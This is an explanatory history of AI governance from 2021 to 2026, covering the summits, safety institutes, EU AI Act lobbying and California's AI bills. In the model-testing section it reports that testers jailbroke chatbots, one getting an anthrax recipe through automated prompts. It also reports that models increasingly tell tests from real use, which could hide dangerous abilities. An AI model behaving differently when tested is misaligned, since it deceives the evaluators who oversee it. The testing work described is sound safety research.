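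None of this produced a law, but in July the White House obtained voluntary promises from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They agreed to have outsiders test their models before release, to protect the trained models from theft, and to share information about risks with governments and one another. Eight more companies joined in September. The White House named nobody to check whether the companies kept their promises.

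### The executive order of October 2023

Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, went further because part of it was compulsory. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from 1950 that lets a president require information from industry for national defence. A company that was developing a large enough model, or planned to, had to tell the Commerce Department about:

- its training plans, and how it protected the training process from intruders;
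- who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how the company guarded them;
- the results of its safety tests, including tests for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks.

The duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of computer clusters with a theoretical top speed of at least 10^20 operations a second also had to report them. Running at full speed, a cluster of that size would reach the 10^26 threshold for models in about 12 days. Real training runs achieve perhaps 40% of the top speed, so it would take about a month.

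No model known at the time had passed the general threshold. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold, so the order was aimed at the next generation of models. With a threshold based on computing power, a company knows before training whether the rule applies to it. But developers keep learning to get more out of the same computation, so a fixed threshold covers fewer of the dangerous models over time.

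Safety researchers had promoted such thresholds for months before the order, and *Politico* reported in December that staff at RAND, Jason Matheny's organisation, had helped draft it. This is stronger evidence of the community's influence than exists for most policies of the period. But the order gave officials only information, with no power to stop a company from releasing a model after reporting an alarming test result. The next president could also cancel the order on his own authority, as Donald Trump did in January 2025.

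### Bletchley Park

Sunak announced in June 2023 that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety. He chose Matt Clifford, an investor, and Jonathan Black, a former diplomat, to lead the preparations. The taskforce supplied much of the technical expertise. Its advisers included Bengio and Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that tested models for dangerous abilities.

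The summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park. The community's links to governments had grown since the Puerto Rico conference, which had no government speakers. The organisations invited to the summit included FLI, the Center for AI Safety, the Alignment Research Center, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and Open Philanthropy. Critics of the community's priorities, such as the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, also attended.

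Sunak also invited China, over objections from some in his own party. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* quotes him as saying that a serious strategy "has to begin with engaging all the world's leading AI powers".

Governments produced three things at Bletchley:

1. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, quote its list of worries: deliberate misuse, loss of control, cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. The word "extinction" does not appear in it, and it created no legal duty.
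2. A smaller group, without China, agreed with leading developers that governments should be able to test important models before and after release. This too was voluntary.
3. The participants commissioned a scientific report on AI's capabilities and risks, with Bengio as its chair.

In 2016 White House officials wrote that fears of superintelligence should have little effect on policy. In 2023 the American and Chinese governments both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which treated loss of control as a real risk. That was a large change in what officials could say without embarrassment. But signing required very little of them, and Sunak had said a week earlier that Britain would not "rush to regulate".

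### Seoul

South Korea and Britain hosted the next summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Its main result was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The 16 companies that signed, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Samsung and China's Zhipu AI, each promised to publish a safety framework before the following summit, in Paris. Each company would decide in advance what level of risk it considered intolerable and explain how it would measure that risk. It would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

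The idea of "responsible scaling policies" came from the AI safety community. METR, the testing group that grew out of the Alignment Research Center, proposed them in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. Within eight months the practice had become an international commitment.

Each company sets its own thresholds, though, and decides whether its models have crossed them. Several signatories missed the Paris deadline. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. They also found that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some of these practices into law. These promises may therefore matter most as a basis for legislation, since legislators can require companies to follow frameworks they have already written.

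Ten governments and the European Union also agreed at Seoul to link their testing institutes in a network, which first met in San Francisco that November.

### Whom the summits served

Just before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including Britain's Trades Union Congress, wrote to Sunak calling it a "missed opportunity". They said he had let a few large companies shape a closed event on remote risks and had left out the workers and communities already affected by AI, for instance through automated dismissals or credit decisions. Harris made a similar point in London on the first day of the summit, when she asked whether it was not existential for an old man to be thrown off his health plan by a faulty algorithm.

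Others saw a commercial motive. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of using fear to win rules that would suppress open research. Meta had a commercial interest too, because it gave its models away for others to build on and had the most to lose from such rules.

Defenders answer the first complaint by pointing to a division of labour. Araujo and colleagues argue that the agencies responsible for each sector are better placed to deal with AI's effects there, while the most advanced models change so quickly that governments need a dedicated body to keep up. The declaration's signatories also mentioned fairness, privacy and human rights. The division of labour is a good answer if the other agencies do their part. The critics had reason to doubt that they would, because Britain's policy in 2023 was to leave AI to its existing regulators without giving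 them new powers.

The summits produced no rules of the kind LeCun feared, so his charge fits their outcome poorly. A better-fitting complaint is that the leading companies appeared beside heads of government as responsible partners, and in return gave promises that nobody could enforce. Organisers could reply that only the companies had the models, and that a government with no legal power over them had to ask for their cooperation.

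Personal links between the companies and the government also continued. In a September 2026 letter (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026), the chair of the Commons science committee, Chi Onwurah, asked why Clifford, who by then had a global lobbying role at Anthropic, could remain chair of a public research agency that funds AI. She called this "a clear conflict of interest". It is the kind of career move that the critics had worried about, though a job taken three years later does not prove that Clifford favoured Anthropic in 2023.

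### The International AI Safety Report

Of the three Bletchley products, only Bengio's report gives researchers a regular hearing. An interim version came out just before the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The writing team of more than 30 sends early drafts to specialists, then a full draft to a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, to senior scientists, and to reviewers from companies and civil society.

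The nominees give technical comments, which the writers may accept or reject. On the UN's climate panel, by contrast, governments approve the summary line by line. Bengio's arrangement prevents diplomats from controlling the text, but it also means no government has agreed to anything in it. The report contains no policy recommendations.

Many people from the AI safety community worked on the 2026 edition. Its writers came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and Apollo Research, among other places, and Allan Dafoe, Miles Brundage, Anders Sandberg and Helen Toner reviewed it informally. The writing group also included Sayash Kapoor, and the senior advisers included Arvind Narayanan. Both are Princeton researchers known for their scepticism about claims of imminent superintelligence. Officials reading the 2026 edition therefore got a text that both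 the community and sceptics had worked on, whereas the chapter they read in 2014 was by two members of the community, Nick Beckstead and Toby Ord.

The report's central idea is an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The community had long argued about whether to act early or wait, and both sides can accept this version of the problem. The report found more evidence than in 2025 that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in cyberattacks. It also found that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a dangerous ability might go unnoticed before release.

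The 2026 edition has three weaknesses as a channel to governments. It left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, which the first edition had covered, giving critics of the summits new grounds for complaint. Its list of countries that nominated experts includes China but not the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. A yearly report also goes out of date quickly. In February 2026 the edition reported that AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person half an hour. By May, Britain's institute had seen models complete a simulated network attack that takes a skilled human 20 hours. The two results aren't directly comparable, because completing a task once is easier than doing it reliably, but a minister relying on the February figure would have been badly out of date.

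### The British and American institutes

Britain's taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September 2023 and the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit that November. The United States announced its own institute at the same time, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that mostly develops measurements and technical standards. Japan followed in February 2024. Araujo and colleagues found that all three institutes were technical bodies inside government that concentrated on advanced AI and had no regulatory powers. The European Union's AI Office, set up in 2024, also tests models, but it has the power to enforce the EU's AI Act.

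The British institute always had a much larger budget than the American one. Britain started with £100 million and had committed £360 million by May 2026. The American institute had about a dozen staff and $10 million in 2024. Its yearly allocation was still $10 million in late 2026, around one-eighth of Britain's, as ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) notes.

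Both institutes recruited from the AI safety community and from the companies whose models they would test. Christiano became head of AI safety at the American institute in April 2024, after *VentureBeat* reported that some NIST staff objected to him because of his links to effective altruism. At the British institute, Geoffrey Irving came from Google DeepMind to lead research, and Jade Leung became chief technology officer. Leung had helped to build Oxford's governance group and then worked at OpenAI.

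By May 2026 the British institute had roughly 100 employees, who came from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Employees other than senior leaders could earn at most £145,000 a year, and many had turned down multimillion-dollar offers. Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake when he joined to avoid a conflict of interest. Selling was a much stronger safeguard than a promise to stay out of certain decisions, but it was expensive. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and might soon be worth $900 billion, according to The Star.

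### How a model test works

At first access was patchy. *Politico* reported in April 2024 that most of the leading companies had not yet let the British institute test their models before release. That August the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and by the end of the year the two institutes had jointly tested new models from both companies. A test now goes roughly as follows:

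1. The company agrees to take part. In the United States it signs an agreement covering tests before and after release.
2. It gives the testers access to the model. American testers often receive a version with weaker safeguards or none, as NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains, because a model that refuses every dangerous question would hide what it knows. Some tests can take place on classified systems.
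3. The testers measure what the model can do. In one British exercise, the model has to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network.
4. They also try to break its safeguards. One British team used an algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it produced a recipe for making anthrax at home. The same team got past the protections of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours.
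5. They report the weaknesses to the company, which tries to fix them and replies.
6. The company decides whether to release the model.

The British institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, so its testing is more than a formality. Its work on Anthropic's Mythos model is probably the best example of its value. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws, and the institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access. The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely.

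But an institute can examine only what a company shows it. The British researchers do not learn how developers train their models. They share many results only with certain agencies and companies, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the gaps were or whether the companies fixed them.

### New names and new missions

In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed Britain's AI testing institute the AI Security Institute. It would focus on crime and national security, with a new team on criminal misuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The same day, he announced a government partnership with Anthropic to use AI in public services and research. The government called such deals a way of "turbocharging productivity" (ADS Group, *UK AI Security Institute established*). The partnership made the government Anthropic's business partner while it was also testing Anthropic's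 models. The government reached a similar agreement with OpenAI that July.

The change of name affected the institute's research less than it might seem. The institute still studies cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, the manipulation of people and the risk that models deceive their testers. These were already its priorities, and most are also priorities of the AI safety community. It dropped the subjects that mattered most to ethics researchers.

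In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He made it industry's main contact in the government and asked it to assess foreign models as well as American ones. It kept testing, though many in the community had expected it to fade away. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. It had also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated its earlier ones to match the administration's priorities. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) presented the agreements as part of a broader change of mind at the White House.

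The testing expanded while the organisation was in trouble. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, stayed about three months. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in July that he had left without a permanent replacement. The head of NIST has been acting director since. By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and had stopped publishing its research.

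Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that politicians would soften or suppress findings that embarrassed the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more money and attention, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Both could happen, but if the centre no longer publishes its results, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone is altering them.

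In August 2026 the administration completed a framework that asks American companies to let the government see powerful models before release, but participation remains voluntary, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. A month later the White House still had not published the framework, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

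### When a company refuses

Events in September 2026 showed how much Britain's AI Security Institute depends on companies' consent. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) described this as the first time the company had bypassed the institute. On 24 September, *Politico* reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers. The official reason, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), was to make sure that American systems were secure before anyone shared them with partners. By then Anthropic had withheld a second model from the institute within a month, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

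The institute had no legal means of responding to any of this. It can test a model after release, as any customer could, but not if the company keeps the model from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April. Ministers can complain. The White House dropped its request after 17 days, and The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported that developers could again give Britain early access without upsetting the administration. Britain could lose that access if the White House changes its position again.

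In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) conclude that the institute should rely less on early access to models. They suggest that it help build a British industry of private testers, using Inspect, the institute's free testing software, which several other governments already use. It could also study neglected problems, such as how countries could verify each other's promises about AI. This is sensible advice for an institute whose access is uncertain, but none of it replaces testing models before release, and private testers would also need the companies' permission.

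The other remedy is a legal power. On 12 October, ministers announced measures to protect the country from increasingly powerful AI (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). The same month, the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems, wherever the companies are based. Enforcing that against an American developer would be difficult if Washington objected, but a company that wanted to sell in Britain's large market would have a reason to comply.

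The institute has also gained influence as an adviser to the prime minister. Leung had already advised Keir Starmer on AI. In September 2026 his successor, Andy Burnham, made her vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to a new AI taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). On 30 November the institute published its directors' *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

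That day Prime Minister Burnham told a committee of MPs that, in the view of the government's institute, AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, though the institute was not certain. The institute also warned that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Loss of control over AI was also the central worry of the community's researchers, who had asked the British government in 2014 to include AI in its horizon scanning.

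Burnham plans to make control of AI the main goal of Britain's year leading the G20, the group of the largest economies, and wants its members to sign a "Manchester compact" in November 2027. He will need support from the United States, but Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

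## 2021 to 2025: lobbying over the EU AI Act and the California and New York laws

The promises that companies made at Bletchley and Seoul were unenforceable, but part of the AI safety community had been trying since 2021 to shape laws that could be enforced. FLI started by commenting on the European Union's draft AI Act and went on to write whole articles for it. By 2024, American groups were sponsoring their own bills, which meant they had to find legislators to carry them and give up some provisions to win votes.

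### A gap in the European draft

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by use, with strict rules for software that screens job applicants and almost none for spam filters. A general-purpose model, which can do both jobs and thousands of others, had no clear place. In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Uuk (2026) recalls that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and others pointed out this gap in that summer's public consultation. Uuk runs FLI's European policy work, so he is not a neutral source, but the dates support his account. FLI published its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021) on 4 August, almost 16 months before ChatGPT's release.

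The first official text on the subject went against FLI. In November 2021 Slovenia, which was chairing the Council of member governments, proposed that selling a general-purpose system should not by itself bring anyone under the Act. Whoever adapted the system for a high-risk use would carry the duties. FLI answered in May 2022 with three draft articles, printed in the Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022):

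- Developers would have to meet the Act's standards for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, assess foreseeable misuse, keep checking for new risks, give safety information to customers and register their systems.
- An outside body would examine each developer's documents and quality controls before the system went on sale.
- The original developer would normally count as the responsible party, though a company that adapted the system could become responsible too.

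FLI argued for these articles on the grounds that a flaw in one model would spread to every product built on it, that small European companies couldn't inspect the American models they bought, and that checking one developer would cost less than checking hundreds of its customers. These arguments had little to do with the risk of human extinction.

Many groups with no interest in superintelligence supported all of this. Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022) records that in October 2022 FLI published a letter in which ten civil society organisations, including the digital rights groups EDRi and Access Now, asked for binding duties on developers. The following April, the AI Now Institute released a brief with more than 50 signatories that made much the same demand. One of its lead authors was Timnit Gebru, who had just criticised FLI's pause letter.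 Safety and ethics researchers seldom wrote papers together, but they wanted nearly the same clause.

In December 2022 the Council agreed that some of the rules for high-risk systems should also apply to general-purpose ones, and left the details to the Commission. *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that investigates corporate lobbying and campaigns against it, blamed the delay on company lobbying. The Council was a week from finishing its draft when ChatGPT appeared, according to Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, so ChatGPT cannot have had much influence on the draft's clause on general-purpose systems.

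### Who met whom in Brussels

ChatGPT mattered more in the European Parliament. In March 2023 the two members leading its work on the Act, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed to class systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), which covers the year to mid-October, lists 277 meetings about AI reported by members of the Parliament. March had the most, with 67. Of the 277 meetings, 185 were with companies or trade associations and about one in ten were with civil society. The imbalance was greater at the Commission, where senior officials held 97 meetings on AI, 84 with industry, including ten with Google, and 12 with civil society.

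The Parliament dropped the high-risk label in June. It proposed instead that developers of "foundation models", which others can adapt to many tasks, should identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, rights and democracy. Corporate Europe Observatory attributes this change to the lobbying. The timing is consistent with this, but some members had their own objections to the label. Axel Voss, a German conservative, said it would cover many activities "that are not risky at all". A year earlier, FLI had cited Voss as an ally because he wanted the Act to cover general-purpose systems.

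*OpenAI lobbied the EU to avoid harsher AI regulations* (Weatherbed, June 2023) reported that OpenAI was among the companies asking for lighter duties. A month earlier, Sam Altman had asked the US Senate for a licensing agency. Altman also said OpenAI would leave Europe if it could not comply, then withdrew the threat. Meta sent governments a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of articles. No nonprofit could match that detail on every article, though FLI came close on the few it cared about.

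In July, Brakel and Uuk (2023) set out FLI's demands for the final negotiations in *FLI Position Paper*, again asking for outside assessment of general-purpose systems. They added a "know your customer" duty, requiring developers to find out what their business customers planned to do with a model, check on them later, and cut off access if necessary. They also wanted to create a new EU agency, the AI Office, and to close a loophole that would let developers escape the rules by declaring that nobody should use their system for high-risk purposes.

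The community disagreed about whether the law should put foundation models in a separate class. Brakel and Uuk opposed this because they feared that developers would withhold models from European customers to avoid the stricter rules. RCG, a Spanish-speaking group that studies global catastrophic risks, wanted a separate class. It proposed especially strict rules for "frontier models", which the law would at first identify by the computing power used to train them.

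### The revolt of November 2023

By October the negotiators were discussing tiers, with outside audits for the most capable models. Google (2023) told governments that any extra tier should depend on how models perform in tests, not on computing power, and that voluntary codes should settle the details. Google was right to prefer tests, because computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do. But the tests it had in mind barely existed in 2023, and a regulator needs some way of knowing which models to test.

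On 9 November the three largest member states, Germany, France and Italy, opposed any rules for foundation models at a Council working group, and the Parliament's representatives ended the meeting two hours early, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023). Ten days later Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) described a joint paper in which the three governments proposed codes of conduct, initially without penalties. They argued that the danger lies in how people apply AI and not in the technology, according to Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*. Microsoft and OpenAI had been making the same argument to the Commission.

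Two start-ups had a lot to do with this. Mistral AI, founded in Paris in May 2023, raised €105 million within four weeks and opened a lobbying office that summer, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023). Its advisers included Cédric O, France's former digital minister. The other was Germany's Aleph Alpha, which had just raised $500 million. Both feared that heavy regulation would stop them from catching up with American competitors.

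Brakel and Uuk had already replied to this argument in July. They wrote that Europe was behind because it lacked computing power, money and talent, and that weaker safety rules would supply none of these. They pointed to airlines, whose passengers' risk of death fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008 while traffic grew by 5% a year. The comparison shows that strict regulation can coexist with growth in a mature industry, but not that an 18-person company could afford to comply. However, rules for only the largest models would not have applied to Mistral, whose first model, released that September, was far below the size that the EU eventually chose.

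Supporters and opponents of the proposed rules campaigned until the last talks. On 27 November, technology trade associations complained that the rules had unclear scope and definitions (DOT Europe's *AI Act* (2023)). The next day, AI experts defended the rules in a letter to the German government (quoted in Verfassungsblog (2023)). The Future of Life Institute, in *Protect the EU AI Act*, called an exemption for foundation models "a dangerous misstep" and warned that the Act would become a paper tiger.

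### What the Act kept

The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 after a session of about 36 hours. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documents, inform the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, though developers of free and open-source models need to do only the last two. Stricter duties apply to any model with "systemic risk", open or closed. Its developer must evaluate it, have testers attack it, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training had already taken twice as many operations as the Act's threshold.

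| What FLI asked for | What the Act contains |
|---|---|
| Duties on the developers of general-purpose models | Yes |
| The same duties for all such models | No, two tiers |
| Assessment of foreseeable risks | Only for models with systemic risk |
| Assessment by an outside body before release | No |
| "Know your customer" checks | No |
| An AI Office | Yes, as part of the Commission |

FLI thus got the principle it wanted into the Act, but not the strongest means of enforcing it. Wachter's *Loopholes in EU AI Regulation* argues that lobbying left the whole Act too dependent on companies certifying themselves.

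It is uncertain how much the safety community contributed to this result. Digital rights groups wanted the same duties, and ChatGPT gave politicians a reason to act. The best evidence for the community's influence comes from its critics. Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting inside the Commission, later complained that general-purpose AI had arrived amid "enormous time pressure" and "apocalyptic scenarios", and Silicon Continent lists FLI's pause letter as part of that atmosphere. Corporate Europe Observatory, by contrast, argues that talk of existential risk helped the companies by getting their executives meetings with political leaders and drawing attention away from present harms. Both effects could have occurred, since fear of AI got Altman meetings with ministers and also made it awkward for them to exempt his product.

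### The code of practice and the Digital Omnibus

The Act left most of the practical detail to a code of practice, which nearly a thousand participants helped to draft, and lobbying shifted to the code too. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) summarised a Corporate Europe Observatory report on the companies' pressure and described a letter of objection from the US mission to the EU. The Commission published the code in July 2025. Its safety chapter brought back a weaker form of FLI's outside assessment. Companies that sign it promise to use independent evaluators for their riskiest models, unless a model is no riskier than one already assessed or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The code is voluntary, but a company that rejects it must show in another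 way that it complies with the Act.

The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model, order it off the market and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the most advanced models must address risks including loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

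The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that entered into force a week before that date, did not weaken or delay these duties, but it postponed the rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and policing, to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028. So the part of the Act that the safety community had fought for came into force well before the part that mattered most to ethics researchers. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment also gave the AI Office new powers to carry out inspections and impose daily penalties. These powers cover AI products as well as models. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) explains that the Office alone supervises a product whose maker also built the underlying model.

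Staffing may now limit the EU's enforcement of the AI Act more than the law does. The AI Office has more than 125 employees, but Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted only 36 in the unit that evaluates advanced models. Britain's institute, which has no power to compel anyone, has almost three times as many people.

### A new wave of lobbyists in Washington

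American companies had also been organising at home. In May 2024, seven months after its investigation of Open Philanthropy's fellows, *Politico* reported that a new wave of AI lobbyists was gaining the upper hand in Washington. IBM and Meta led the loosely coordinated campaign, which also included Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, several start-ups and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. They told Congress that AI was far more a business opportunity than an existential danger, and that strict rules would give America's lead to China. A licensing system would have especially hurt IBM and Meta because they released models for anyone to download.

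*Politico* found that some legislators had changed their tone. In 2023 Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had said he was "freaked out" by advanced AI and called for regulation. By 2024 he co-chaired the House's AI task force and, before he would legislate, wanted to know "what is the threat or the harm that we're trying to stop". His Republican co-chair, Jay Obernolte, had spent months talking with IBM and its allies. He called licences "the wrong path" and said his colleagues no longer expected an army of evil robots.

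Lieu's request was reasonable, and the community could meet only half of it. Its members could name precise threats, such as a model that helps a novice build a biological weapon, but could not show that existing models posed them. In January 2024 RAND, which Open Philanthropy was funding, published an experiment in which teams planned biological attacks with or without a chatbot. There was no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. Advocates could answer that a law takes years to pass and should be ready for future models, but legislators would then be acting on a forecast.

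The lobbyists may have had little to do with the change, because Congress was passing few laws of any kind, but the outcome suited them. That same month Chuck Schumer's bipartisan group published its plan for AI policy, which called for $32 billion a year in research spending and did not propose licensing. Each of the other three senators in the group had hosted one of the fellows *Politico* had raised concerns about, so if the fellows were there to bring about licensing, they had failed.

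### California's SB 1047

The most important American AI bill of 2024 was California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced in February. In California, outside groups can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to write and promote it. The sponsors of SB 1047 were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth organisation Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic inequality. Nobody in the AI safety community had tried to influence legislation so directly before.

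The final version covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered an adapted version if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The developer had duties at each stage:

1. Before training, it had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol. Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill* quotes the wording on both the shutdown and the protocol.
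2. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm" and take reasonable care to prevent one. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.
3. Each year from 2026, it had to hire an outside auditor.
4. After a safety incident, it had 72 hours to tell the state's attorney general.

"Critical harm" meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, for example from a biological weapon, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or crimes committed by a largely autonomous AI. This definition answered Lieu's question fairly exactly. The bill also protected whistleblowers and required data centres to check any customer buying enough computing power to train such a model.

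### The case against the bill

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Andreessen Horowitz and eight of California's Democrats in Congress campaigned against it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it.

The most serious objection concerned open models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall them, and anyone can cheaply remove the safeguards. Opponents said that no company would publish a powerful model if it could be held responsible for what others did with it, and that academics and start-ups would then lose the free models they depend on. Wiener partly addressed this objection by limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled and by making anyone who spent more than $10 million adapting a model responsible for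 the result. But a bioterrorist would need to spend far less than that, so the original developer could still be held responsible in the cases the bill was meant to address. Supporters thought this was right because developers should take the most care before a release that cannot be undone. The two sides disagreed more about whether openly releasing the most powerful models is worth the risks than about the text of the bill.

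Opponents also argued that nobody yet knew how to test for catastrophic abilities, so a developer could do its best and learn only from a jury, after a disaster, that its care had not been "reasonable". But American companies already owe reasonable care to people whom their products might hurt, so this part of the bill would have changed their legal position less than critics implied. OpenAI mainly objected that national security was a matter for Congress and that each state might write different rules. This objection was weaker because Congress was not preparing rules of its own.

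Wiener amended the bill in August, largely in response to a letter from Anthropic:

- He dropped plans for a new state agency, though a nine-member Board of Frontier Models remained.
- Developers would have to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" of safety.
- False statements to the state would no longer count as the crime of perjury.
- The attorney general could seek the main penalties only if a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat.

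The last change was the sponsors' biggest concession. The bill was meant to prevent harm, but a company with a poor safety plan would now have risked little until something went wrong. In return for the changes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs.

The state Senate had passed an earlier version by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August by 48 to 16, according to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* gives the vote as 41 to 9, probably because Assembly members can add their votes after the roll call.

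### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that it chose which models to cover by their size and cost. Smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones, he wrote, so the bill could give people a "false sense of security". He also objected that it applied the same strict standards to even the most trivial uses of a large model, regardless of whether the model was used in a risky setting. He rejected two of the opponents' other arguments, accepting that there was a real problem to solve and that California might well have to act alone if Congress did not.

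Newsom's objection to the threshold has some merit, and it also applies to Biden's executive order, but it is an odd reason for a veto. If small models are dangerous too, the remedy is to cover more models, which the companies that asked for a veto did not want. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), who supported the bill, answered the veto message line by line in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*. He pointed out that the required safeguards mostly meant having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it.

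The three sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world. Their statement, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), also promised further legislation, a possibility Newsom had left open. According to California Compute, on the day of the veto he announced a panel of experts that included the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill.

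### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

The panel reported in June 2025 and recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Wiener rewrote another bill, SB 53, based on its advice. Encode (formerly Encode Justice) and Economic Security California Action were again the sponsors, joined by a newer group, the Secure AI Project. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

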